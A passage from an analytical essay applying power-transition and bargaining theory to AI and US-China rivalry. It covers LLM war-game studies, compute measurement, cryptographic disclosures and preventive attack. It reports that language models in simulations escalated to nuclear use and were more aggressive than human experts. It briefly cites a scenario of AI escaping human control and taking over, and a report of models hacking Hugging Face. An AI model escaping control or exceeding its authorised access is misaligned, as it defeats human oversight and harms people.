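The simulation cannot help settle whether the rising power or the hegemon attacks, because Payne made the first state the aggressor in every game. That state was the rising power in some games and the hegemon in others.

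The scoring may explain why no model made a concession. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The game had no bargaining range in Fearon's sense, so it left out the puzzle of why states fail to find a deal. A model that conceded something would usually have fallen further behind. Even so, the lack of even a symbolic concession in more than 300 turns is striking.

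### Reputations that were out of date

The games are better evidence about reputation. The models could see the military balance every turn, so the part of prestige they had to judge was the opponent's willingness to fight.

In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, several times threatening more than it did. On turn 19 it chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident then turned into all-out nuclear war. Its opponent, Gemini 3 Flash, had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on its threats. In another game, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to victory and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

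This resembles the lag that Gilpin describes and Hawtrey's point about yielding. In games without a deadline, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. Payne cautions that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive.

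### A closing window, varied at random

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) used a simpler design that isolates causes better. Chupilkin wrote five scenarios based on recent conflicts, such as a humanitarian intervention and an attack on a breakaway island. In each he varied seven facts, including the chance of victory, domestic support, expected deaths and whether the window of opportunity would close soon or stay open for a year. He ran each of the resulting 640 versions 100 times on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, asking it to rate its support for an invasion from 0 to 100.

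The average score was 35. High domestic support raised it by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. International condemnation lowered it by almost 10 points, and military deaths, civilian deaths and economic damage each had a smaller effect. A closing window made a statistically significant difference in only two of the five scenarios.

The closing window seems to matter a great deal in Payne's games, but it hardly matters in Chupilkin's study. Chupilkin's result is better evidence about cause and effect, because he compared otherwise identical situations with and without the window. But he described the window in one line of a list and didn't explain what the country would lose by waiting. Gilpin's leaders fear a lasting decline, which is a different problem from a military plan that expires in a few weeks.

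The models may also differ. When Chupilkin repeated the test on other models, the more capable GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the closing window more weight than GPT-4o mini did. The models in both studies now have successors, and neither set of results is a safe guide to how the newer models would behave.

### Models as advisers

Defence ministries are exploring language models for intelligence analysis and planning, though Payne notes that nobody proposes to let the models make nuclear decisions. For these uses, stable advice matters more than whether the simulations confirm a theory of war. In Chupilkin's tests, average support for an invasion ranged from 2 out of 100 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This difference between models was larger than the effect of any single fact about the war on GPT-4o mini's answers.

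Payne's results show that one model's behavior can also vary a great deal. GPT-5.2 would have looked safe to anyone who tested it only in crises without a deadline. In half of those games, it went no further than deploying nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. An official who described a crisis to the model as the last chance to act might therefore get very different advice than a colleague who described the same crisis without a time limit.

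At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but real leaders face consequences that players in a game do not. A fairer comparison puts people and models through the same exercise. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues did this in 2024 with a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the national security experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

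An adviser with these habits could reinforce the fear that Gilpin considers most dangerous. Officials who already believe their country is declining would probably say so in their briefing, and the model might return a fluent case for acting now, which they could mistake for an independent opinion. As a precaution, they could describe the same crisis to the model several times, with and without the statement that the country is declining, and see whether the recommendation changes.

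The same comparison would test the theory better if a researcher assigned the decline at random, said nothing about what backing down would lead to, and let the two sides sign an agreement. A public agreement calmed Tingley's respondents, but Payne's simulations with AI models did not include a treaty.

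## Whether advanced AI could open a gap between power and prestige

In Gilpin's theory, a new technology destabilises the international system when it strengthens some states much more than others before reputations and rules can adjust. If every country gained equally from AI, the ranking of states would not change. If one country pulled ahead slowly and visibly, the others would have time to revise their opinion of it and perhaps renegotiate the rules.

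Advanced AI means AI that can do most economically or militarily important cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. It could make a country's economy grow faster, strengthen its armed forces, or speed up AI research.

### Economic growth

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that AI may change what national power consists of. Industrialisation made some resources far more valuable, so countries that happened to be rich in the raw materials for steel gained from the invention of railways. Likewise, if machines gradually replace human mental work, a large educated population might count for less, and chips and electricity for more. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) also treats AI as affecting the population, economy and political capacity from which a state draws its power.

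*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

The measured effects are much smaller so far. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as Caixin Global (2026) summarises it, reports productivity gains of 14 to 50 per cent. No large economy has recently grown by close to that much, so these gains must come from particular kinds of work. The same report gives robots a 12 per cent success rate in real-world tasks.

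The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology such as electricity makes a country more powerful only after many industries have adopted it, which takes decades. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy, partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could spread new machinery from one industry to another. If AI follows this pattern, a state that has the second-best models but uses them in more industries could gain more than the state with the best.

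How much a delay matters also depends on how fast AI makes an economy grow. The table compares two economies that start at equal size, each growing by 3 per cent a year. One adopts advanced AI and moves to a faster rate, and the other does the same later. The table shows how many times larger the first economy is once both are growing at the faster rate.

| Yearly growth with AI | Follower seven months behind | Follower two years behind |
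|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 20% | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| 100% | 1.47 | 3.77 |

Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by roughly seven months. That delay would hardly matter at any growth rate a large economy has ever reached. It would matter a great deal if output doubled every year, but that is unlikely on Ding's argument, because factories, hospitals and ministries would have to adopt the technology at the same speed.

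Economic growth is also easy to see, so an AI boom would probably raise a country's prestige along with its power, as growth did for Japan and West Germany after 1945. International rules would probably not change as quickly. India, for example, could not gain a permanent seat on the UN Security Council unless the present permanent members agreed, however much its economy grew.

### Military capability

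Most alarmingly, AI could let one nuclear power disarm another, by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defence nearly perfect. The state that managed this would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others.

Fearon, whose bargaining models explain why misjudged power can lead to war, does not expect advanced AI to let a state disable a rival's nuclear weapons. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he points out that the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation against a real opponent. If Fearon is right, even a state with a huge lead in conventional forces could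 not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

The current evidence mostly concerns cyberattacks. In June 2026, intelligence officials from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the model's strongest capabilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Armed forces also already use commercial models. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* notes that Anthropic's Claude supported American military operations in Iran.

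Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, and armed forces usually buy and learn to use new equipment slowly, which limits how much power a state gains from a lead in models. But a military lead is harder for others to see than an economic one. A government can display a missile without making it less useful, but if it shows what its AI can break into, the target fixes the weakness. Japan had the same difficulty in 1904, when it could not prove its strength without revealing its plans. Because hidden strength earns no prestige, AI is more likely to open a gap between power and prestige through military capability than through economic growth.

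### AI that speeds up AI research

A country whose models were slightly better at research could use them to build the next generation sooner, and those models would be better still at research. Researchers call the extreme version of this an intelligence explosion. It could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one, because a fixed delay matters more when growth is faster, as in the bottom row of the growth table.

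AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. The change coincided with new training methods, so it does not show that AI was doing the research. More recently, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors.

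Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites a larger estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's models have been getting better at predicting text four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Other measures of the models' abilities have not accelerated as much, and researchers disagree about why.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) examines one reason why AI progress might not keep accelerating. Many improvements in training methods help much more in very large training runs than in small ones. Some past progress in software may therefore have depended on the growing supply of chips, and progress would slow if automated researchers had only the existing chips to work with. Davidson thinks the effect is small, but says that AI companies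 would have to publish more data to settle the question. If the effect is larger than he thinks, a lead in AI research will be hard to extend without a lead in computing power.

Rivals can also copy the leader. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. CNAS, a Washington think tank, earlier estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. At that rate, a follower who waited a year would pay about a quarter as much. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts also think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

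A leader's AI models are easiest to copy when they are on the market, because a rival can question them and train its own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. It cannot do this with models the leader keeps to itself. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed three such models, from August, September and November. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above the company's strongest released model. A rival country's spies could still steal an unreleased model, but the country would need enough chips to run it on a large scale.

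The usual estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare only released models. They would understate the American lead if American companies were holding back more than Chinese ones, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they are.

### The United States and China at the end of 2026

By most measures, China is close behind the United States in model quality and far behind in computing power. Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months.

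| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models, according to Epoch AI | Since 2023 | At the frontier | Seven months behind on average |
| Notable models, according to Caixin Global | 2026 AI Index | 50 | 30 |
| Share of the world's AI computing clusters by performance, according to Segal | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |

Estimates of the performance gap vary by month and publisher. Stanford's index put it at 2.7 per cent in April 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence estimates of 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, when a model from the Chinese company Zhipu topped a global ranking for agentic coding. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record.

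Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that China could fall as much as nine months behind. Ahmed blamed American export controls on chips, the state of China's own chip industry and a crackdown on distillation. This supports Wohlforth's argument that a leading state can act to stop its techniques from spreading. On the American side, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that the total computing power of Google's AI chip shipments doubled in a single quarter, as the number of chips rose by about 65 per cent and the chips became more powerful. The chips shipped between July and September 2026 together had as much computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100s, which researchers often use as a unit.

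Adoption is harder to compare, and the available figures are older. A Chinese government agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. In a Pew survey earlier that year, about a third of American adults said they had used ChatGPT. Factory robots are a rough indicator of adoption in industry, since many use little AI, but China installed about 295,000 of them in 2024, more than eight times as many as the United States. According to the Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Chinese open-weight models are also much cheaper to use than the best American ones. Their lower price should help them spread abroad.

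The two countries are nearly level if the quality of models decides the contest, but the United States is well ahead if computing power does. If Ding is right, adoption will matter most, and nobody has good figures on adoption yet.

### Where the lead could go

The numbers from the bargaining models illustrate how different outcomes would change the gap, but they don't predict how China and the United States would fare in a real war. In these models, the rising state has 0.30 of the benefits and can expect 0.45 from a war, which is its 0.55 chance of winning minus costs of 0.10.

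| Who leads in AI | Rising state's chance of winning | What it can expect from war | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dominant state, moderately | 0.35 | 0.25 | Closes, because war now offers less than the 0.30 it has |
| The dominant state, by a lot | 0.10 | 0.00 | Reopens in the other direction |
| The challenger | 0.75 | 0.65 | Widens |
| Each in turn, by a little | Between 0.50 and 0.60 | Between 0.40 and 0.50 | Stays about the same size |

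If the United States leads, AI renews its position as the dominant state, and the old ranking becomes more accurate. A very large lead would create a new mismatch. With a 0.90 chance of winning, the dominant state could expect 0.80 from a war, more than the 0.70 it already has, so it would have reason to demand new terms. Gilpin hardly considers a dominant state whose power has grown beyond what its own order gives it.

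A Chinese lead comes closest to the danger Gilpin describes, because China's power would further exceed its current rank and privileges. Whether its prestige kept up would depend on how it took the lead. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* asks whether a Chinese company could create a public moment "that changes global perception." If one did, governments would revise their view of China within days, and most of the remaining gap would be between its power and the rules. If China kept a breakthrough secret, its prestige would also lag behind its power.

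When the lead is small and keeps changing hands, neither state gains lasting power over the other. The two could avoid war despite these swings if they agreed on suitable terms. With these costs, giving the rising state a share between 0.50 and 0.60 would keep it from fighting when its chance of winning was 0.60, and would keep the dominant state from fighting when that chance was 0.50. Both would accept some fixed share throughout unless the chance swung by more than 0.20. But a small, changing lead does make the ranking unclear, which Wohlforth considers dangerous.

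Reputations may also change more than power does. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) recalls that American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value when the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in early 2025. China's computing power had not suddenly grown. A well-publicised model can therefore raise a country's prestige faster than its power grows.

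As of December 2026, released models are most consistent with a small lead that might change hands, while computing power and unreleased models point to an American lead. There is less evidence for a Chinese lead, though Zhipu's success in June shows that a Chinese company can briefly come first in an important field.

AI could open the clearest gap between power and prestige among countries ranked below the United States and China. Segal counts only three notable European models in 2024, and thinks that countries without frontier AI might never catch up if AI begins to improve itself quickly. Britain and France would keep their Security Council vetoes while their relative power shrank. They would then have more prestige than power, and the rules that protect them might make both China and the United States impatient.

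### Why governments will count AI power differently

Rendall and colleagues argue that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting," and that existing assessments of it are imprecise and often wrong. Governments are therefore likely to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. A state might not know its own strength, because a rival could have secretly broken into its systems before a confrontation began. Hawtrey's earlier point about the difficulty of measuring national strength now applies to a technology that changes every few months.

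Kreps thinks the long, ambiguous period before advanced AI arrives is the most dangerous, and that a faster, more open race might be safer because states would soon share an understanding of what the technology can do. Brundage replies in the same volume that the speed of the race already leads companies to neglect safety. Kreps's argument also relies on openness, which competition tends to reduce. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a mistaken belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could be as destabilising as a correct one.

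Even publicly available models are hard to rank. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the same data can give different lags in months, depending on how the lag is defined. Suppose American models score 150 in January and 156 in July, and a Chinese model scores 152 in September. China is eight months behind if the lag is counted from the American model that scored just below the Chinese one, two months if counted from the one that scored just above, and six months if counted from March, when a straight line between the two American scores reaches 152.

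The scores have no natural unit. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an index such as Epoch AI's resembles an IQ scale, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. A gap of 3 per cent might therefore be trivial, or it might separate a model that can do a job from one that cannot. The scores also do not measure how well a country's companies and armed forces use the models they have.

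### Estimating training from outside

Computing power seemed easier to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued for basing regulation on the amount of computing power used to train a model, because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it without learning trade secrets. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic. The paper acknowledged that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

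On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, linked the leading models to roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the computing power used for Claude, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

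The figures do not necessarily conflict, because "most" allows exceptions. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* repeats a guess of about 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Mythos. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) also thinks the company's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶. But Anthropic had corrected outsiders before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) relayed the company's statement that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model.

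A tenfold error has practical consequences. At 40 per cent of their top speed, about 30,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs in a little over three months. A run of 10²⁷ would need 300,000 chips for the same time. Google's quarterly supply of new chips could handle more than 60 of the smaller runs at once. China has much less computing power, but it could probably carry out several, and foreign intelligence services would find a smaller run harder to detect. backslashN worries that this undermines proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

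Outsiders had already seen what the released models could do, so if they overestimated the computing power behind them, they must have underestimated Anthropic's methods. The company was more skilful than its reputation suggested, but the American lead also rested less on chips, whose export the government can block, and more on ideas, which rivals can steal or work out for themselves. A government that judged the balance by counting chips would have misjudged both the company's skill and the basis of the American lead.

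The companies cannot judge one another's strength accurately either. McCandlish said that Anthropic believed it trained models more efficiently than its competitors, but had no access to their data. Companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as admitting that his disclosure in November gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand." He published it anyway because he wanted developers to agree on safety limits. Chinese technology sites reported Anthropic's figures within a day, so a company's reputation can quickly catch up with its power when it publishes.

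Pachocki proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities, as Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower, 137 against 149.

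Adding up the computing power used in training would not solve the problem. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 model used less than a tenth as much computing power as the underlying model's pretraining, but improved the model far more per operation than pretraining did.

Anthropic has promised to let independent evaluators inspect its internal work, which could help the American public and government understand that work better. But Beijing may not believe evaluators invited by an American company, and a Chinese company may not allow similar inspections.

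### Cryptographic findings that nobody else can check

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers.

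American officials had already sent mixed signals. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." On the same day, it joined two other federal bodies in saying there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if the weaknesses endangered state secrets, which a rival would spend a fortune to read, but not ordinary bank accounts. By the end of the week, an official was telling Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (*The world is not ending*, 2026) that people did not need to hoard food.

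Foreign governments now know that the United States has learned something important about breaking codes, but not how much. The two companies backed up their statements by moving the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. They would hardly take on that expense over a trivial flaw, so by Fearon's reasoning the move makes it believable that the discovery exists. But foreign governments can infer little from it about whether an attack would take an hour or a year, or whether the NSA could already carry one out.

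In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so the company could publish the details, and any cryptographer in Beijing or Moscow could study them. The December findings concerned cryptography that people rely on, and the company kept the details secret. If this becomes the usual practice, outsiders will know least about the discoveries that matter most for power.

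The secrecy also leaves the US government uncertain. The flaws are in the mathematics and have always existed, and the companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs." A Chinese laboratory might have found the same flaws and said nothing. Any advantage will also shrink as organisations change their encryption, though a state that has recorded old messages might still be able to read them.

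If the findings are as serious as the NSA's wording suggests, and only the United States has them, the dominant state is stronger than others can tell. Gilpin usually describes the reverse, an old leader whose prestige now exceeds its power. But governments that fear the worst might now overrate American abilities, so the announcement could have left American prestige either below or above American power.

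### Companies and AI systems as powers

Governments paid for much of the research behind nuclear weapons and the internet, but private companies lead in AI. Segal contrasts the $3.3 billion the US government spent on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. The AI Index later put the private figure at $285.9 billion. Segal thinks these companies could set standards before governments do, or cut weaker states off from AI in a dispute.

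If AI companies became a new kind of international actor, Gilpin would call it a systems change, not just a change of leader. But wealth and secret knowledge are not enough to make a company such an actor. Unlike states, Anthropic and OpenAI do not protect a population in return for taxes. They sell services, have no armies, and depend on governments to enforce their contracts and guard their data centres. Gilpin treats a state's interests as those of its ruling coalition, so an AI company could become very influential by joining the coalition in Washington while the international system remained a system of states.

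The relationship between the companies and the US government is unsettled. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon quarrelled over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. By December Anthropic was consulting officials before it published. Caputo and colleagues report that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called on the companies to behave responsibly and serve the public good, and reminded them that they had promised this in an agreement with the White House. The government does not fully control the companies if it has to remind them of their commitments, but they had also gone to the government with their discovery.

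Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China. The structure of the industry may help the Party. Gul counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones, so Beijing could do without any one of its companies more easily than Washington could. If AI companies become powers in their own right, they are more likely to do so first in the United States.

A company would be closer to a new kind of actor in international politics if it could defend itself against states, or if governments had to accept its terms to keep their armies and economies running. The contest for leadership would then include companies that have no territory to exchange and no seat in any treaty organisation.

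Rendall and colleagues consider two more radical changes that could follow from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A state that controlled it might gain enough of an advantage to replace international anarchy with hierarchy, in effect governing all other states. Gilpin thought that no state had ever completely controlled an international system, so this would be a much larger change than one leading state replacing another. Or the AI might escape human control and take the top position itself.

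Today's AI systems are very far from being independent powers. They have no territory or revenue of their own, though The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. If AI systems did become independent powers, Gilpin's theory would offer little guidance, because he had no settled explanation of why one kind of actor replaces another. Prestige would also work differently, because governments judge one another partly by how they have fought and bargained in the past, and a new kind of actor would have no such record.

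## Who would move to close a gap made by AI

AI could weaken either the United States or China relative to the other. If China caught up, American leaders would face Gilpin's classic problem of holding old privileges with less power to back them. If the United States pulled far ahead, Chinese leaders would have the stronger reason to act early, even though China is the rising state by most other measures. The state in the lead might also use its advantage to demand new rules, and an ally could draw both countries into a war neither had planned.

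### A dominant state losing its lead

American leaders who saw China catching up might want to act while they still had the advantage. The United States already restricts chip exports, and it could escalate to cyberattacks and sabotage before it considered open strikes.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), examines three scenarios in which a government might use force over advanced AI. It concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on the technology than to prevent one. This may be because a state with a monopoly has already seen what the technology can do, while a state trying to prevent one has to act on a forecast. The monopoly holder's new capabilities might also make an attack easier.

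Nuclear history offers a partial comparison. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back. It did bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China now has hundreds.

An attack would probably also achieve less against AI than against a uranium plant. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but it leaves published methods, downloaded models and most of the researchers in place. Export controls are slower but far less dangerous, so to choose an attack, American leaders would need to believe that the controls had failed and that little time was left.

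### A rising state that AI leaves behind

In the bargaining example, the rising state has a 0.55 chance of winning a war against the dominant state. Suppose both states expect AI to reduce that chance to 0.10 in the next period. The dominant state is now gaining power, so the rising state has a declining state's motive for preventive war.

With costs of 0.10 each, the rising state can expect 0.45 in every period from a war now, which is worth 9.0 in total. If it waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole stake. After that, the dominant state could expect 0.80 from a war, so it would leave the rising state no more than 0.20. Waiting is therefore worth at most

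1 + 0.95 × 0.20 / 0.05 = 4.8.

The rising state attacks, even though it is more likely than not to win today and both sides agree on the odds. It would attack as long as each side's losses from war were below about 0.21. A nuclear war would cause far greater losses, so the rising state has good reason to look for a less destructive option.

Sabotage might be worthwhile for the rising state. It can insist on at least 0.45 under the present balance but can hope for no more than 0.20 after the shift, so each period of delay is worth at least 0.25 to it. An operation with an even chance of causing one period of delay would be worthwhile if the state's expected losses from it, including any from retaliation, were below 0.125.

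Hendrycks and his co-authors expect governments to reason in roughly this way. They argue that a rival close to superintelligence threatens other states whether or not it can control what it builds, so those states will disable the project before it succeeds. Governments could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally attack data centres. Because data centres are hard to protect, Hendrycks and his co-authors think no government would dare make an all-out bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the situation between the AI superpowers.

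If it works, this kind of deterrence avoids the commitment problem, because the leader never gains a decisive advantage and nobody has to trust its promises about how it would use one.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach a similar prediction through a different argument. They take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race to superintelligence: the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this. If both are true, a rival has good reason to attack an American project before it is finished. Tight security would not remove the danger, because China has more reason to attack if its spies cannot steal the research. If they can steal it, the United States loses its lead.

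They see only three ways around this. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, which they think unlikely for a project that needs so much energy, equipment and staff. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race would be so close that the United States would have no time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The players risked no real losses, so the game is weak evidence of how governments would behave.

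### Would China see the danger in time?

In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) lists the four main variables in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the RAND study. They are the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, what its drawbacks would be, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable anyway. The risk of preventive attack is highest when leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first state to develop advanced AI will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind may think it has time to catch up.

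Chinese leaders may not hold these beliefs. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that China could plan to be a fast follower. It would let American companies reach advanced AI first, steal or copy what it could, and try to put the technology to better use. Attacking the companies doing the expensive early work would then be counterproductive. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use a system built by a private American company.

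IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. It also predicts that China will follow American projects closely, because American security probably won't be good enough to prevent it. Scepticism makes an early attack less likely, but if Chinese leaders suddenly changed their minds when the United States was already far ahead, they would have little time to look for alternatives to attacking.

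Governments would also have to choose when to act and what to target. Both choices are harder now that companies can train leading models with less computing power than outsiders had assumed, because the decisive step might be a new method known to only a few researchers. A government that acted early might provoke a crisis over a project that would have failed anyway.

Covert sabotage is also a poor basis for deterrence. Mueller points out that threats of retaliation lose their force when the victim can't tell who attacked. Sabotage also fails to deter a company that mistakes it for a software fault, because the company will fix the fault and carry on. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their readiness to sabotage common knowledge, but the covert methods they consider least likely to cause a diplomatic crisis are also the easiest to overlook.

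Researchers who want to prevent an attack disagree about whether to protect the data centres. The RAND study that Clark describes recommends dispersing, hardening and duplicating them so that an attack would achieve less. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of winning or slowing the race. Hendrycks and colleagues want dangerous projects to remain vulnerable, so they favour understandings not to fortify data centres, like the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. Resilience makes more sense than vulnerability if an attack based on exaggerated fears is a greater danger than a reckless project succeeding. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance instead of threats of attack.

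### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

If Fearon is right that AI will struggle to defeat nuclear deterrents, a nuclear-armed state that fell behind would lose influence but could still protect its independence, so it would have less reason to attack early. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he concludes that fear of a rival getting advanced AI first does not justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

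He bases his reasoning on how nuclear weapons have already changed conflict between great powers. He compares great-power war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with the American one, but the United States cannot safely invade it. An AI boom that made the American economy several times larger would not make an invasion safe.

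Fearon also expects threatened states to adapt. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States could move its missile submarines to Lake Superior and Russia could move its own to Lake Baikal. If missile defences became nearly perfect, an attacker could smuggle warheads into the country or deliver them by sea. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. These responses would restore deterrence, but some would create new dangers of accident and theft.

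The main reply is that governments might not share his confidence. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that a government that thought its deterrent was about to fail could feel compelled to strike first. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to use force in a crisis. Fearon partly agrees. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike.

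Hendrycks and colleagues also reply that AI could give a state great advantages without defeating nuclear deterrence. Their examples are a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure and a new generation of drones. Fearon accepts that better AI might help a state take marginal territory from a nuclear power. He thinks it would be much less useful against vital interests, because the victim could threaten nuclear escalation.

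Nuclear weapons also deter limited attacks less reliably than they deter invasions. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might expect to keep an attack on data centres limited, since neither side would want a nuclear war. This seems a stronger objection to relying on deterrence than the idea of a perfect first strike. But a state confident in its nuclear weapons would have less to gain from such an attack.

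### A leader with new demands

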